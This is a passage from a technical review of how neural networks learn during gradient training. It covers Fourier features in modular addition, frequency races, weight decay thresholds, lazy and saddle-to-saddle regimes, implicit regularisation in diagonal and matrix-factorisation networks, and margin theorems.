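To predict an order of learning, the paper replaces the one-hot encoding with a more general one. It takes any list *x* of *p* numbers that average zero and encodes the number *a* by rotating the list *a* places. The network has to output the encoding of *a* + *b*. The list is a sum of waves, and the strength of each frequency in *x* is the size of its Fourier coefficient.

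The central theorem concerns the first race. Among neurons of length 1, those with the highest utility have three cosine lists at the strongest frequency, with equal amplitudes. Their phases are aligned, apart from a shift that depends on x. The highest utility is

√(2/(27p³)) × (strength of the strongest frequency)³

Because of the cube, if two neurons have the same length and have already aligned, the one at a frequency with half the strength takes eight times as long to become active.

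Six active neurons at the strongest frequency are enough to produce that wave's full contribution to the target. The residual then loses that wave but is otherwise unchanged, so the second-strongest frequency has the advantage in the next race.

The researchers tested this with p = 20 and 18 neurons. Their list x contained only frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts a loss of about 6.56 before the network learns anything, 1.56 after it learns one frequency, 0.31 after two and 0 after all three. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a simulation of the alternating scheme from the same starting weights gave nearly the same curves.

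The paper proves which neurons have the highest utility, that aligned active neurons stay aligned, and that six of them suffice. But it assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active together, whereas the scheme activates them one by one. Its formula for the jump times gives only lower bounds because it treats alignment as instantaneous.

According to the theorem, the utility also has no other local maxima, so almost every dormant neuron would turn to the strongest frequency. This appears to be wrong. Suppose a neuron already has a pure wave at a frequency with half the maximum strength, and its utility is 1. Moving one per cent of its squared length to the strongest frequency removes about 0.015 of utility and adds only 0.008, because utility depends on the cube of the length and a small component therefore contributes very little. The neuron is at a local maximum and will stay at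 the weaker frequency. The drops can still occur in the same order, since such a neuron accumulates utility more slowly, but the starting weights influence which frequency each neuron adopts.

### Equal strengths

With one-hot inputs, the starting weights matter even more. A list with a single 1 contains every frequency at the same strength, so the rule "strongest first" no longer gives an order. *Sequential Group Composition*, which extends this theory, assumes that no two features have the same priority, which is false for ordinary modular addition with one-hot inputs.

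The tie doesn't affect the function that a successful network computes. Once the network has learned all the waves, in whatever order, it outputs 1 − 1/p for the right answer and −1/p for each wrong one. Apart from an overall scale, these are the scores that the margin theorem predicts. This agreement is only weak evidence that the two accounts describe the same solution, because only one function has zero squared error on the full table, and any account of a network that reaches zero error must predict that function. The accounts can still differ about features and weights, which depend on how the tie is broken.

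### The equations for one frequency

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* and the work of He and colleagues both analyze individual neurons to find the answer. A neuron's lists of weights start out random and contain every frequency, each with its own amplitude and phase. Both analyses use cross-entropy loss and very small initial weights.

When the weights are this small, all scores are close to 0 and the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Raising the right answer's score slightly lowers the loss by 1 − 1/p times the change, while raising a wrong answer's score increases the loss by 1/p times the change. Training therefore widens the gap between the right answer's score and the average score. Each score is a sum over neurons, so every neuron can widen its own part of the gap independently.

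The calculation behind the margin theorem already gives a neuron's part of this gap. As before, let U, V and W be the amplitudes of its three lists at frequency k, and α, β and γ their phases. Write δ for the misalignment α + β − γ. Up to a constant, the neuron's part of the gap is

sum over k of U V W cos δ

No term in this sum mixes two frequencies. Gradient flow changes the weights in proportion to the slopes of the sum, and with a suitable unit of time each frequency obeys

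dU/dt = V W cos δ

dV/dt = U W cos δ

dW/dt = U V cos δ

dδ/dt = −(VW/U + UW/V + UV/W) sin δ

The three terms in the last equation come from α, β and γ turning. Each term is divided by the amplitude of its wave because the same push turns a small wave further than a large one.

U V W sin δ therefore stays constant, which explains phase alignment: as the amplitudes grow, sin δ has to shrink. If all three amplitudes are equal and the misalignment starts at 60 degrees, doubling the amplitudes makes their product eight times as large, so sin δ falls to an eighth of its initial value and the misalignment to about 6 degrees. If the misalignment starts above 90 degrees, the amplitudes shrink until it has fallen to 90, then grow. Only a misalignment of exactly 180 degrees would persist, and any small disturbance removes it.

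He and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their network, in which both inputs share one list. They find that the phases align while the weights are still of the same order as at the start. They assume each neuron starts with only one frequency, and they analyze a simplified flow that omits the approximation errors. They prove separately that frequencies that start at zero stay negligible during this early stage.

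These equations also explain why the two kinds of account predict the same features. He and colleagues point out that, for small weights, reducing the cross-entropy loss amounts to increasing the average margin, which Morwani and colleagues maximise in their proof. With one-hot inputs, the highest utility of a neuron of length 1 is √(2/27)/p^(3/2), and the maximum margin is only p/(p − 1) times that, because the margin compares the right answer with the average wrong answer, while the utility compares it with the average of all answers.

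Gradient flow moves each neuron in a direction that increases the margin theorem's objective from the first steps, even without a penalty. This explains the cosines in Gromov's runs better than a theorem about vanishing penalties can, although his networks used squared error. But this early effect acts on each neuron separately, so it does not make the neurons cover all the frequencies or balance their contributions, as a maximum-margin network must.

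### The race between frequencies

If a frequency starts with aligned phases and three equal amplitudes, the four equations reduce to one for the common amplitude z:

dz/dt = z²

Its solution is z(t) = z(0)/(1 − z(0) t), which becomes infinite at time 1/z(0). Suppose a neuron has one frequency that starts at 0.10 and another that starts at 0.08. They would become infinite at times 10 and 12.5. At time 9.9 their values are

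0.10/(1 − 0.99) = 10

0.08/(1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.38

The larger amplitude began 25 per cent ahead and is now 26 times the smaller one, because an amplitude's relative growth rate increases with its size. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would still be 1.25.

The equation assumes small weights, so it stops being accurate well before anything becomes infinite. The leader therefore has limited time to pull away, and smaller starting weights give it more time, which leaves a purer wave. If small-weight growth ends when the leader reaches 1, starting weights of 0.10 and 0.08 end at a ratio of 3.5, while 0.010 and 0.008, which have the same initial ratio, end at a ratio of 26.

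Misalignment delays a frequency's growth. A frequency that starts at 0.10 with a misalignment of 60 degrees would still become infinite just before time 11, sooner than an aligned one that starts at 0.08. With a misalignment of 120 degrees, it would shrink at first and not become infinite until about time 14.6, later than the aligned one.

He and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket mechanism" because each frequency's random starting values determine its chance of dominating. Their theorem covers the case in which all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then comes to dominate with high probability, in a time that scales as (log p)/p divided by the starting amplitude. When amplitudes also differ, the evidence comes from simulations, in which frequencies that started larger and better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps.

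The equations assume squared activation, but the main experiments by He and colleagues use ReLU. They report that networks with squared activation often train badly, since a few neurons that happen to have favourable phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. To justify the substitution, they trained a network with ReLU and replaced the activation afterwards. Accuracy stayed perfect with squares, fourth powers and absolute values, and fell to about 4 per cent with cubes or with no activation function. They infer that the network's accuracy depends mostly on the symmetric part of ReLU, which has the same value at x and −x. They also show that, in a ReLU neuron with one frequency, the gradient adds some weight at multiples of that frequency, and the amount falls off with the square of the multiple.

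*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tests the race more directly. The researchers trained a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on the full table for p = 7. They also ran the small-weight equations from the same starting weights and compared the results for 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these. Guessing among the three frequencies would have been right about a third of the time. The test is small, but it concerns individual neurons, and the margin theorem does not predict which frequency each neuron will develop.

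### Weight decay as a threshold

Weight decay of strength λ changes the equation for an aligned frequency to

dz/dt = z² − λz

The right-hand side is positive when z is above λ and negative when z is below it, so a frequency that starts above λ grows and one that starts below it shrinks toward zero. With λ = 0.09, the frequency that starts at 0.10 grows to about 1.76 by time 25, while the one that starts at 0.08 falls to about 0.04.

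For misaligned frequencies, a change of variables gives the threshold. If we write each amplitude as exp(−λt) times a new amplitude and replace the time t with s = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, the new amplitudes follow the equations without decay, with s as the time variable. As t grows, s increases more and more slowly and stays below 1/λ. A frequency therefore survives only if, without decay, its amplitude would have become infinite before time 1/λ.

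For λ = 0.09, the limit is 11.1. The frequency that starts at 0.10 with a misalignment of 60 degrees barely meets it, and the one with a misalignment of 120 degrees does not. If none of a neuron's frequencies meet the limit, the neuron shrinks towards zero. In a surviving neuron, the same frequency dominates as without decay, because decay slows all the neuron's frequencies equally.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a general form of this threshold and looks for it in networks of 2,000 neurons with p = 113. The networks trained on 80 per cent of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Consistent with the threshold, most neurons shrank almost to nothing. The few that grew had nearly pure frequencies.

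The strength of the decay greatly affected the outcome. Without decay, the network fitted all its training data, including the random labels, and got none of the held-out sums right. At λ = 0.0001 it fitted everything and generalised almost perfectly. At 0.0005 it generalised but no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 it could not learn at all. A threshold that rises with λ fits this pattern, at least from 0.0001 upwards. It does not explain the failure without decay, since a frequency can still become dominant when λ is zero, as happens in Gromov's networks.

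### Where the waves come from

Both the utility calculation and the equations of He and colleagues begin by writing the weights as sums of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this presupposes the answer. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves or of many other kinds of pattern, and someone who didn't already know what trained networks look like would have no reason to choose waves.

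The paper therefore starts from statistics of the training data, which it calls probability signatures. For small weights, the gradient depends on the data only through certain conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each answer given the first input. On the full addition table, every answer is equally likely whatever the first input is, so that probability contributes nothing to the gradient.

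The leading part that remains depends on the joint probability of the second input b and the answer c, given the first input a. For each a, these probabilities form a table with a row for each b and a column for each c. Each row has a single nonzero entry, at c = a + b. Apart from a constant factor, the table is a shift matrix, which moves every entry of a list by a places.

Shifting by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as shifting by 3 and then by 2. Because the shifts commute in this way, there is a set of lists that every shift merely multiplies by a number. To find them, suppose that a shift by one place multiplies a list q by ω:

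q[b + 1] = ω q[b]

Each entry is then ω times the one before. After p places the list returns to its start, so ω^p must equal 1. The entries of each solution are complex numbers that go round a circle in equal steps, and their real parts form a cosine wave. In this basis the equations for different frequencies separate, as they did above, but now the basis comes from the data.

The derivation also predicts which activation functions should work. The useful signal enters through the squared term in the activation's expansion around zero, which tanh lacks. In the experiments, networks with tanh generalised very poorly, while squared activation and ReLU worked well with suitable weight decay. The argument does not strictly cover ReLU, which has no such expansion because it has a kink at zero.

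The researchers also applied the method to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, to show that it can find patterns nobody has assumed in advance. XOR compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. The corresponding matrices share a different basis, the Hadamard patterns, whose entries are all plus or minus the same number. Trained networks did develop neurons concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. An endpoint account could have predicted the same result, since these patterns are the irreducible representations in the group theorem of Morwani and colleagues. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not favour either kind of account.

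An endpoint account also leaves out the fact that, early in training, the loss on randomly labelled examples falls faster than the loss on correctly labelled ones. In an addition table, two different sums that share an input never have the same answer, but two randomly labelled examples that share an input sometimes have the same label. When they do, they reinforce each other through the weights of the shared input.

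All of this depends on an approximation for small weights. In the experiments, the approximate gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. However, the paper does not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

### Groups and longer sequences

*Sequential Group Composition* applies the theory of dormant and active neurons to any finite group and to sequences of k elements. The network raises each neuron's total to the power k, or uses another polynomial of that degree, and irreducible representations again take the place of frequencies. The paper proves that the utility is highest for neurons that use only the representation with the largest value of

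(strength)^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

Here n is the size of the representation's matrices, and C is 1 for representations that are real and 2 for the others.

With one-hot inputs, all strengths equal 1, but for some groups the formula still gives an order, because the representations differ in size and the smaller ones come first. For two real representations of sizes 1 and 2, the smaller one's advantage is a factor of 1.41 when k = 2 and 4 when k = 5. The small advantage at k = 2 may explain why earlier researchers, who worked with pairs of elements, had trouble detecting any order. For addition modulo an odd p, the formula gives no order, because all nonconstant frequencies have the same n and C.

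The rest of the analysis still assumes that a group of neurons becomes active together and that these neurons keep the same representation while they reduce the loss. The researchers observe the second behavior in experiments but do not prove it in general.

Under these assumptions, a two-layer network can add k numbers exactly with (k + 1) 2^(k−1) (p − 1)/2 neurons for odd p. For k = 4 and p = 47, this gives 920 neurons, less than a third of the 2,944 in the margin theorem of Li and colleagues, although exact fitting and maximum margin are different goals. The number of neurons still grows exponentially with k, and the paper shows that two-layer networks cannot avoid this in general. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width needed to learn the task followed the formula.

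Deeper networks can do better by combining the elements step by step. The paper gives explicit weights for two such networks. One is a recurrent network that reads the sequence one element at a time and whose width does not depend on k. The other combines neighbouring pairs in about log k layers. Like Gromov's, these solutions are constructed, and the paper does not prove that training finds them. Some trained recurrent networks did acquire representations one at a time and developed a similar structure.

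### Infinitely many neurons

In a very wide network, one can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron, as Wang and Wang (2025) do in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*. For modular addition with squared activation, the neurons affect the loss only through averages of products of three Fourier coefficients, two from the input lists and one from the output list. In one solution, the average is 1 for products whose three coefficients share a frequency and 0 for all other products.

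Their main theorem states that, under certain conditions, each average changes independently of the others. An average ρ that should become 1 then obeys dρ/dt = C(1 − ρ), with C positive, and approaches 1 exponentially. This equation would describe all of training, whereas the equations for small weights describe only its beginning.

But the conditions are very restrictive. The proof treats the coefficients as real numbers, although Fourier coefficients are generally complex. It also requires that rotating or reflecting all the coefficients rotates or reflects their velocities in the same way. Wang and Wang say networks do not meet this condition by default and suggest building it into the architecture.

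As stated, the theorem seems unable to describe how a network learns modular addition. One of the permitted reflections reverses the sign of every coefficient, so it would have to reverse every velocity too. But each velocity here is a sum of products of two coefficients, and these products stay the same when both signs change. Every velocity would therefore have to be zero, and the network would never learn.

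A more modest result by He and colleagues does apply to modular addition. They consider infinitely many neurons whose input and output phases start independent and evenly spread over the circle. Under their simplified flow, each output phase converges to twice the input phase, and the input phases remain evenly spread. The even spread that Gromov built into his formula comes here from the random starting weights, and training preserves it while aligning the phases.

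## Simple networks in which both accounts can be solved exactly

For modular addition, both kinds of account rest on assumptions that real training may not meet. In some simpler networks, theorists can solve for the whole training path and its endpoint, so they can compare the two accounts mathematically. The accounts agree in several of these networks, although the solution often depends on the size of the starting weights. For one family, matrix factorisation, the attempt to find a norm that training always minimises has failed.

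### The lazy regime

If a network's weights barely move during training, its output depends on them almost linearly. Around the starting weights w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀) · φ(x)

where φ(x) lists how fast the output for x changes as each weight changes. In the lazy regime this approximation holds throughout training. The entries of φ(x) act as the network's features and stay fixed, and training only changes how the network combines them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, call this the kernel regime, after the neural tangent kernel

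K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

which measures how much a step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′.

Write K for the table of these values over all pairs of training examples, and e for the list of training errors. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

de/dt = −K e, so e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0)

This is a complete trajectory account. If K is invertible, the errors vanish as t goes to infinity, and the weights converge to the values closest to their starting point that fit the data. In the endpoint account, training finds the function that fits the data and is nearest to the starting function, in a norm defined by the kernel. Both accounts describe the same function and weights because the endpoint formula is the limit of the path.

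A linear model trained on the input (1, 2) with target 5 can be solved exactly. Its kernel is the single number 1² + 2² = 5, and starting from (0, 0), its weights follow (1 − exp(−5t)) × (1, 2).

Even here, stopping early can give a different function. With several examples, the error shrinks at different rates in different directions. If K has eigenvalues 5 and 0.05, the error along the second eigenvector takes a hundred times as long to halve as the error along the first.

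Woodworth and colleagues recount a result by Chizat and others about when this regime occurs. In networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, making the starting weights very large leads to lazy training, under some technical conditions. Large weights make φ large too, so a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data. Such a network could fit an addition table, but it could not turn random weights into Fourier features. (One explanation of grokking is that networks leave this regime late in training.)

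### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It can only compute what a single matrix computes, but it follows a quite different path through training. Saxe and others solved networks of this kind in 2014. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) works through a compact version in which the network's matrix is W = UUᵀ, where U contains the trained weights, and the training data specify every entry of the target.

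The target matrix stretches space by various factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction is a mode, and its factor μ is the mode's strength. If U starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, the modes don't interact. The network's own strength σ in each mode starts at a small value ε and obeys

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ)

which has the solution

σ(t) = εμ / (ε + (μ − ε) exp(−2μt))

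For small ε, the strength stays near zero until a time of about ln(1/ε)/(2μ), then rises quickly to μ, so the network learns stronger modes first. With ε = 0.0001 and two modes of strength 4 and 1, the network has learned strengths of 4.00 and 0.015 by time 2.5, and 4.00 and 0.99 by time 7. Stopping training at time 2.5 would give a matrix with practically one mode.

A network with one layer would train W directly, and each strength would obey dσ/dt = μ − σ. Both modes would then be 63 per cent complete at time 1. The order of learning comes from multiplying weights together, and the final matrix contains no record of it. The accounts agree on that matrix trivially, because only one matrix has zero loss.

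### Diagonal networks and the size of the start

Diagonal linear networks have many perfect fits, so their endpoint is a real question. Woodworth and colleagues study a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares:

βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ²

The network's prediction is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, but gradient flow acts on the weights p and m. Every weight starts at the same value α, so every coefficient βᵢ starts at 0 whatever the value of α.

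Take the single example (1, 2) with target 5 again, and let E be the training error added up over time. The flow multiplies each pᵢ by exp(2xᵢE) and divides each mᵢ by the same factor. With c = 4E, the coefficients are

β₁ = 2α² sinh(c)

β₂ = 2α² sinh(2c)

where sinh(c) = (exp(c) − exp(−c))/2. Training raises c from zero until β₁ + 2β₂ = 5.

When α is large, a small c is enough. The function sinh is nearly a straight line there, so the coefficients grow in the ratio 1 to 2, as they would in the lazy regime. When α is small, c has to become large, and exp(2c) leaves exp(c) far behind. The final coefficients, from solving this equation, are:

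| Starting size α | Final coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 | −2.46 |
| Limit as α → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | −2.50 |

These runs differ only in the size of the hidden weights. They all start from the same function, use the same data and loss, and reach zero training error.

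Woodworth and colleagues give the endpoint formula for any number of examples. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the fit that minimises

Q(β) = α² × sum over i of q(βᵢ/α²)

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large initialization leads to the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so an initialization approaching zero leads to the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). Fits with a small ℓ1 norm tend to have many coefficients equal to zero.

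They found Q by working backwards from the path, first solving the flow up to some unknown totals, like c in the example, and then looking for a function whose minimum had the same form. The two accounts agree exactly here, including on the weights, since pᵢmᵢ stays equal to α² throughout and the coefficients therefore determine pᵢ and mᵢ. But this agreement hardly tests the endpoint account, because they derived Q from the trajectory.

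In the diagonal network with α = 1, training ends at coefficients of (0.92, 2.04), whereas the fit nearest to the starting weights, a more obvious guess for the endpoint, has coefficients of about (0.82, 2.09).

Whether a small start helps depends on the true rule. A small start hurts if the rule is x₁ + 2x₂, as the table shows. If only r of d coefficients are nonzero, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to r log d for the ℓ1 solution and proportional to d for the solution from a large start.

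### How small is small enough

The limit formula can be inaccurate unless the initial weights are extremely small. Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest sum of squares, but getting close to the smallest ℓ1 norm can require an exponentially small α. The example above approaches its limit quickly as α shrinks because its two inputs differ by a factor of two. If the inputs are (1, 1.1) instead, the limiting fit is (0, 4.55), but starting from α = 0.01 gives (1.30, 3.36). To bring the first coefficient down to 0.1, α has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The results of an experiment with ordinary small weights could therefore easily seem to contradict a correct limit formula.

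The limit also depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights. Suppose that in the original example the weights for the first coefficient start twice as large as those for the second. When the starting weights are large, this moves the limit from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), but as they shrink to zero, the limit stays at (0, 2.5). Woodworth and colleagues prove in general that the ratios between the starting weights stop mattering as α goes to zero, provided the ratios stay fixed. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, point out that if the weights shrink at different rates, training minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm. For example, if the weights start at α for the first coefficient and α³ for the second, the limit becomes (5, 0).

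Width can have the same effect as large weights. When each coefficient is a sum over k pairs of random weights of size α, the starting output grows as α²√k, but the quantity that determines whether training is lazy grows as α²k. A wide enough network can therefore train lazily even when its starting output is close to zero.

Adding layers doesn't change the two limits. With cubes or higher powers in place of squares, Woodworth and colleagues still obtain the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm when the initial weights are large, and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm as the initial weights approach zero. The initial weights no longer need to be exponentially small to get close to the ℓ1 solution.

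Small starting weights and small weight decay can select different solutions. In a network that cubes its weights, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a coefficient β is |β|^(2/3), so an endpoint account based on weight decay minimises the sum of these powers. Consider two training examples, (1, −1, 0) with target 0 and (0, 5, 2) with target 5. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) both fit them. Their ℓ1 norms are 2 and 2.5, so training from vanishingly small weights leads to (1, 1, 0). Their sums of 2/3 powers are 2 and 1.84, so the global minimum with vanishing weight decay is (0, 0, 2.5). The two solutions compute different functions and rely on different inputs.

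### The sequence of saddles

Pesme and Flammarion describe the whole training path in the limit where the initialization scale α goes to zero. Each coefficient in their network is the product of two weights, which gives the same path as a difference of squares up to constant factors. The network takes longer to leave the neighbourhood of zero as α shrinks, so they divide time by ln(1/α). In this rescaled time, the path becomes a series of jumps between saddle points.

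One can find the jumps by adding up, over time, the downhill slope of the loss in each coefficient. Each coefficient's total starts at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be positive only while its total is 1 and negative only while its total is −1. While the total is between these limits, the coefficient is zero. When a total reaches a limit and would otherwise cross it, the coefficients jump to the values with the lowest loss among those whose signs the totals allow.

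For the example (1, 2) with target 5, the slopes at zero are 5 and 10. The second total reaches 1 at time 0.1, when the first is 0.5. The network then jumps to (0, 2.5), where the loss is zero, and stays there.

Pesme and Flammarion also give an example with a less direct route. The right coefficients are (−0.2, 2), and a loss with the saddles they list is

½ (d₁² + 0.4 d₁d₂ + 0.1 d₂²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two coefficients. Their rule then gives:

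| Rescaled time | Coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 |
| 6.67 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 |
| After 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 |

The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero and then turns negative. It can't go straight from positive to negative because its total takes time to fall from 1 to −1. For more than two thirds of the time before the final jump, the network uses only the second input, so an observer could reasonably conclude that training had permanently switched off the first.

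They prove that the sequence always ends at the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which agrees with the limit of Woodworth and colleagues' formula. The proof requires almost no assumptions about the data, which is rare for results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics. But it gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the match got worse after each saddle.

An endpoint formula also comes close to describing every moment of training. The lasso, a standard method in statistics, minimises the loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm. As λ falls to zero, its solution moves towards the same final fit as gradient flow, but continuously. In the example above, the first coefficient never exceeds 0.05 on the lasso path but reaches 0.2 under gradient flow.

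*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that the training path and the lasso path are nevertheless closely related, with training time in the role of 1/λ. The relation is exact if the lasso path meets a monotonicity condition and approximate otherwise. In the example, the average of the coefficients over training up to time t equals the lasso solution with λ = 1/t until t = 6.67. After that, the first coefficient shrinks on the lasso path and the two differ.

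### The nuclear norm conjecture

The success with diagonal networks suggested that matrices might work the same way. Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. In matrix factorisation, one trains two matrices so that their product matches the known entries, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum, which makes the nuclear norm the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm.

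Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained a matrix of the form X = UUᵀ on measurements of an unknown matrix. Measurement i is a sum of the entries of X, weighted by the entries of a matrix Aᵢ. Starting from small U, gradient descent found fits with low nuclear norm, even with too few measurements to recover the unknown matrix. They conjectured that if X starts at α times any full-rank matrix and the final fit has a limit as α goes to zero, that limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all fits.

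They proved it for starts at a multiple of the identity when the measurement matrices commute, as shifts do, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. In that case the path is

X(t) = exp(M) X(0) exp(M)

where M is the sum of the measurement matrices, each multiplied by the total of its past errors. As with c in the diagonal network, only the totals matter, and the order in which the errors occurred drops out.

When the matrices don't commute, the order of the steps matters. A small step along A₁, then A₂, then back along each can move X in a direction that neither matrix produces alone. Gunasekar and colleagues note that with just two measurements, a suitable sequence of errors could generally bring X close to any permitted matrix. A proof would therefore have to use the particular errors that training produces.

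Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found evidence against the conjecture. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many known entries, gradient descent and nuclear norm minimisation both recovered the original matrix, so these cases could not distinguish the two methods. With few known entries, gradient descent reached matrices with higher nuclear norm and lower effective rank, a smooth version of the rank, than nuclear norm minimisation did. This effect was stronger in three-layer networks than in two-layer ones, although the proof for commuting measurements predicts the same minimum nuclear norm solution at every depth.

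They concluded that a single norm may not be able to describe the result and that one should study the trajectory. For a network of N layers that starts with balanced weights, they proved that each singular value σ changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) × (downhill slope of the loss in that direction)

The exponent is 1 with two layers and 4/3 with three, so in the three-layer case larger singular values grow faster relative to their size. Competing Fourier features follow a growth equation of the same form as the three-layer case. For these features, dz/dt = z², and a neuron's useful output is proportional to z³. If σ = z³, then dσ/dt = 3σ^(4/3).

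### Growing norms and greedy rank

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) describes a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem in which training drives every norm of the matrix to infinity. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower right entry is 0, and the upper left entry is missing. Setting the missing entry to 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm.

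The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every perfect fit has determinant −1. Gradient flow from balanced weights never changes the determinant's sign, and many common random initializations make it positive with probability one half. When it starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the other two, which approaches 1. As the lower right entry falls to 0.01, the missing entry must exceed roughly 100, and it grows without limit as the loss goes to zero. The smaller singular value also goes to zero, so the matrix approaches rank 1.

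Razin and Cohen concede that this doesn't strictly contradict the conjecture, which assumes that a limit exists. But the missing entry also becomes large when the known entry is merely close to zero. If the known entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a perfect fit from a positive start requires a missing entry of at least 100 and a nuclear norm above 100, even though a nuclear norm of 2 is possible.

Li, Luo and Lyu then refuted the conjecture with a 4 × 4 example that has a finite limit. The known entries are 1 and 100, in positions that allow both of these completions:

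- The first has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, the smallest possible.
- The second has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights converges to the rank-1 matrix. In their explanation, training is greedy and raises the rank one step at a time. Near zero, the direction in which the loss falls fastest outgrows all others, so training first produces a rank-1 matrix and lowers the loss as far as rank 1 allows. If this matrix fits the data, training ends. Otherwise the network is at a saddle point, where a second direction starts to grow and the rank increases by one. In the example, the first stage gives a perfect fit, so training never reaches the rank-2 matrix with the smaller norm.

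The rank-1 case has a full proof, provided that one direction is strictly the fastest, the loss is smooth enough and the path stays bounded. The later stages need further assumptions about how the flow approaches each saddle. The procedure is also greedy, so it doesn't guarantee the lowest possible rank. It is a trajectory account because it describes the endpoint through a simplified path.

More recent work has not found a single norm that training always minimises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the nuclear norm conjecture does not hold in every case, but notes that training does recover low-rank matrices when the measurements roughly preserve their size. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) suggests a different quantity, a volume defined by the curved geometry of the factorisation, which training seems to maximise.

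Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the hidden penalty instead of deriving it. If trained weights minimise the loss plus some penalty, the gradients of the two must cancel, so one can fit a candidate penalty by matching its gradient to the negative of the loss gradient. The method recovers known penalties and the effect of stopping early. It could not have settled the dispute over matrix factorisation, however, because the loss gradient is zero at a perfect fit and gradient flow follows it exactly on the way there, so there is no discrepancy to measure.

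All the formulas above also assume infinitely small steps. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) describes how the step size η can rule out endpoints. For almost every starting point and step size, gradient descent can converge only to points where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η. In the diagonal network trained on (1, 2), the curvature is about 40 at the fit for vanishing weights and about 4,000 at the fit for α = 10. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200, so gradient descent could converge to the first fit but not the second.

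## Whether training reaches the optimum that the formulas describe

The addition theorem identifies the networks with the largest margin. To conclude that training produces one of them, we need a second theorem, about where training ends. The existing results either assume that training finds a global minimum, guarantee only a KKT point, or require infinitely many neurons. None of them proves that gradient descent on the network in the addition theorem reaches the maximum margin.

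### Global minimisers with a small penalty

Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018). As the penalty λ‖θ‖^r goes to zero, the weights that globally minimise the penalised loss approach the maximum margin. The theorem allows any norm, width or depth.

To see why a small penalty favours a large margin, take a network whose output scales as the cube of its weights and whose margin at norm 1 is γ. At norm ρ its margin is γρ³, and with r = 3 its penalised loss is roughly

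exp(−γρ³) + λρ³

With λ = 10⁻⁶, the lowest value that a network can reach by changing its size is about 0.00055 if γ = 0.02 and about 0.00102 if γ = 0.01. As λ shrinks, the ratio of these values approaches 2, so the global minimum has to have the largest margin. But this compares the two networks at their best sizes and doesn't establish whether gradient descent can get from the worse network to the better one.

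Wei and colleagues prove that one training method reaches the global minimum for two-layer networks with infinitely many neurons. At every step, the method replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with new random ones. If neurons pointing in some direction would lower the loss, a few of the new ones point roughly that way and grow exponentially. The training time is polynomial in the input dimension and the required accuracy. The proof requires each neuron's output to scale as the square of its weights, so it doesn't cover squared activation, where the output scales as the cube.

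### Training without a penalty

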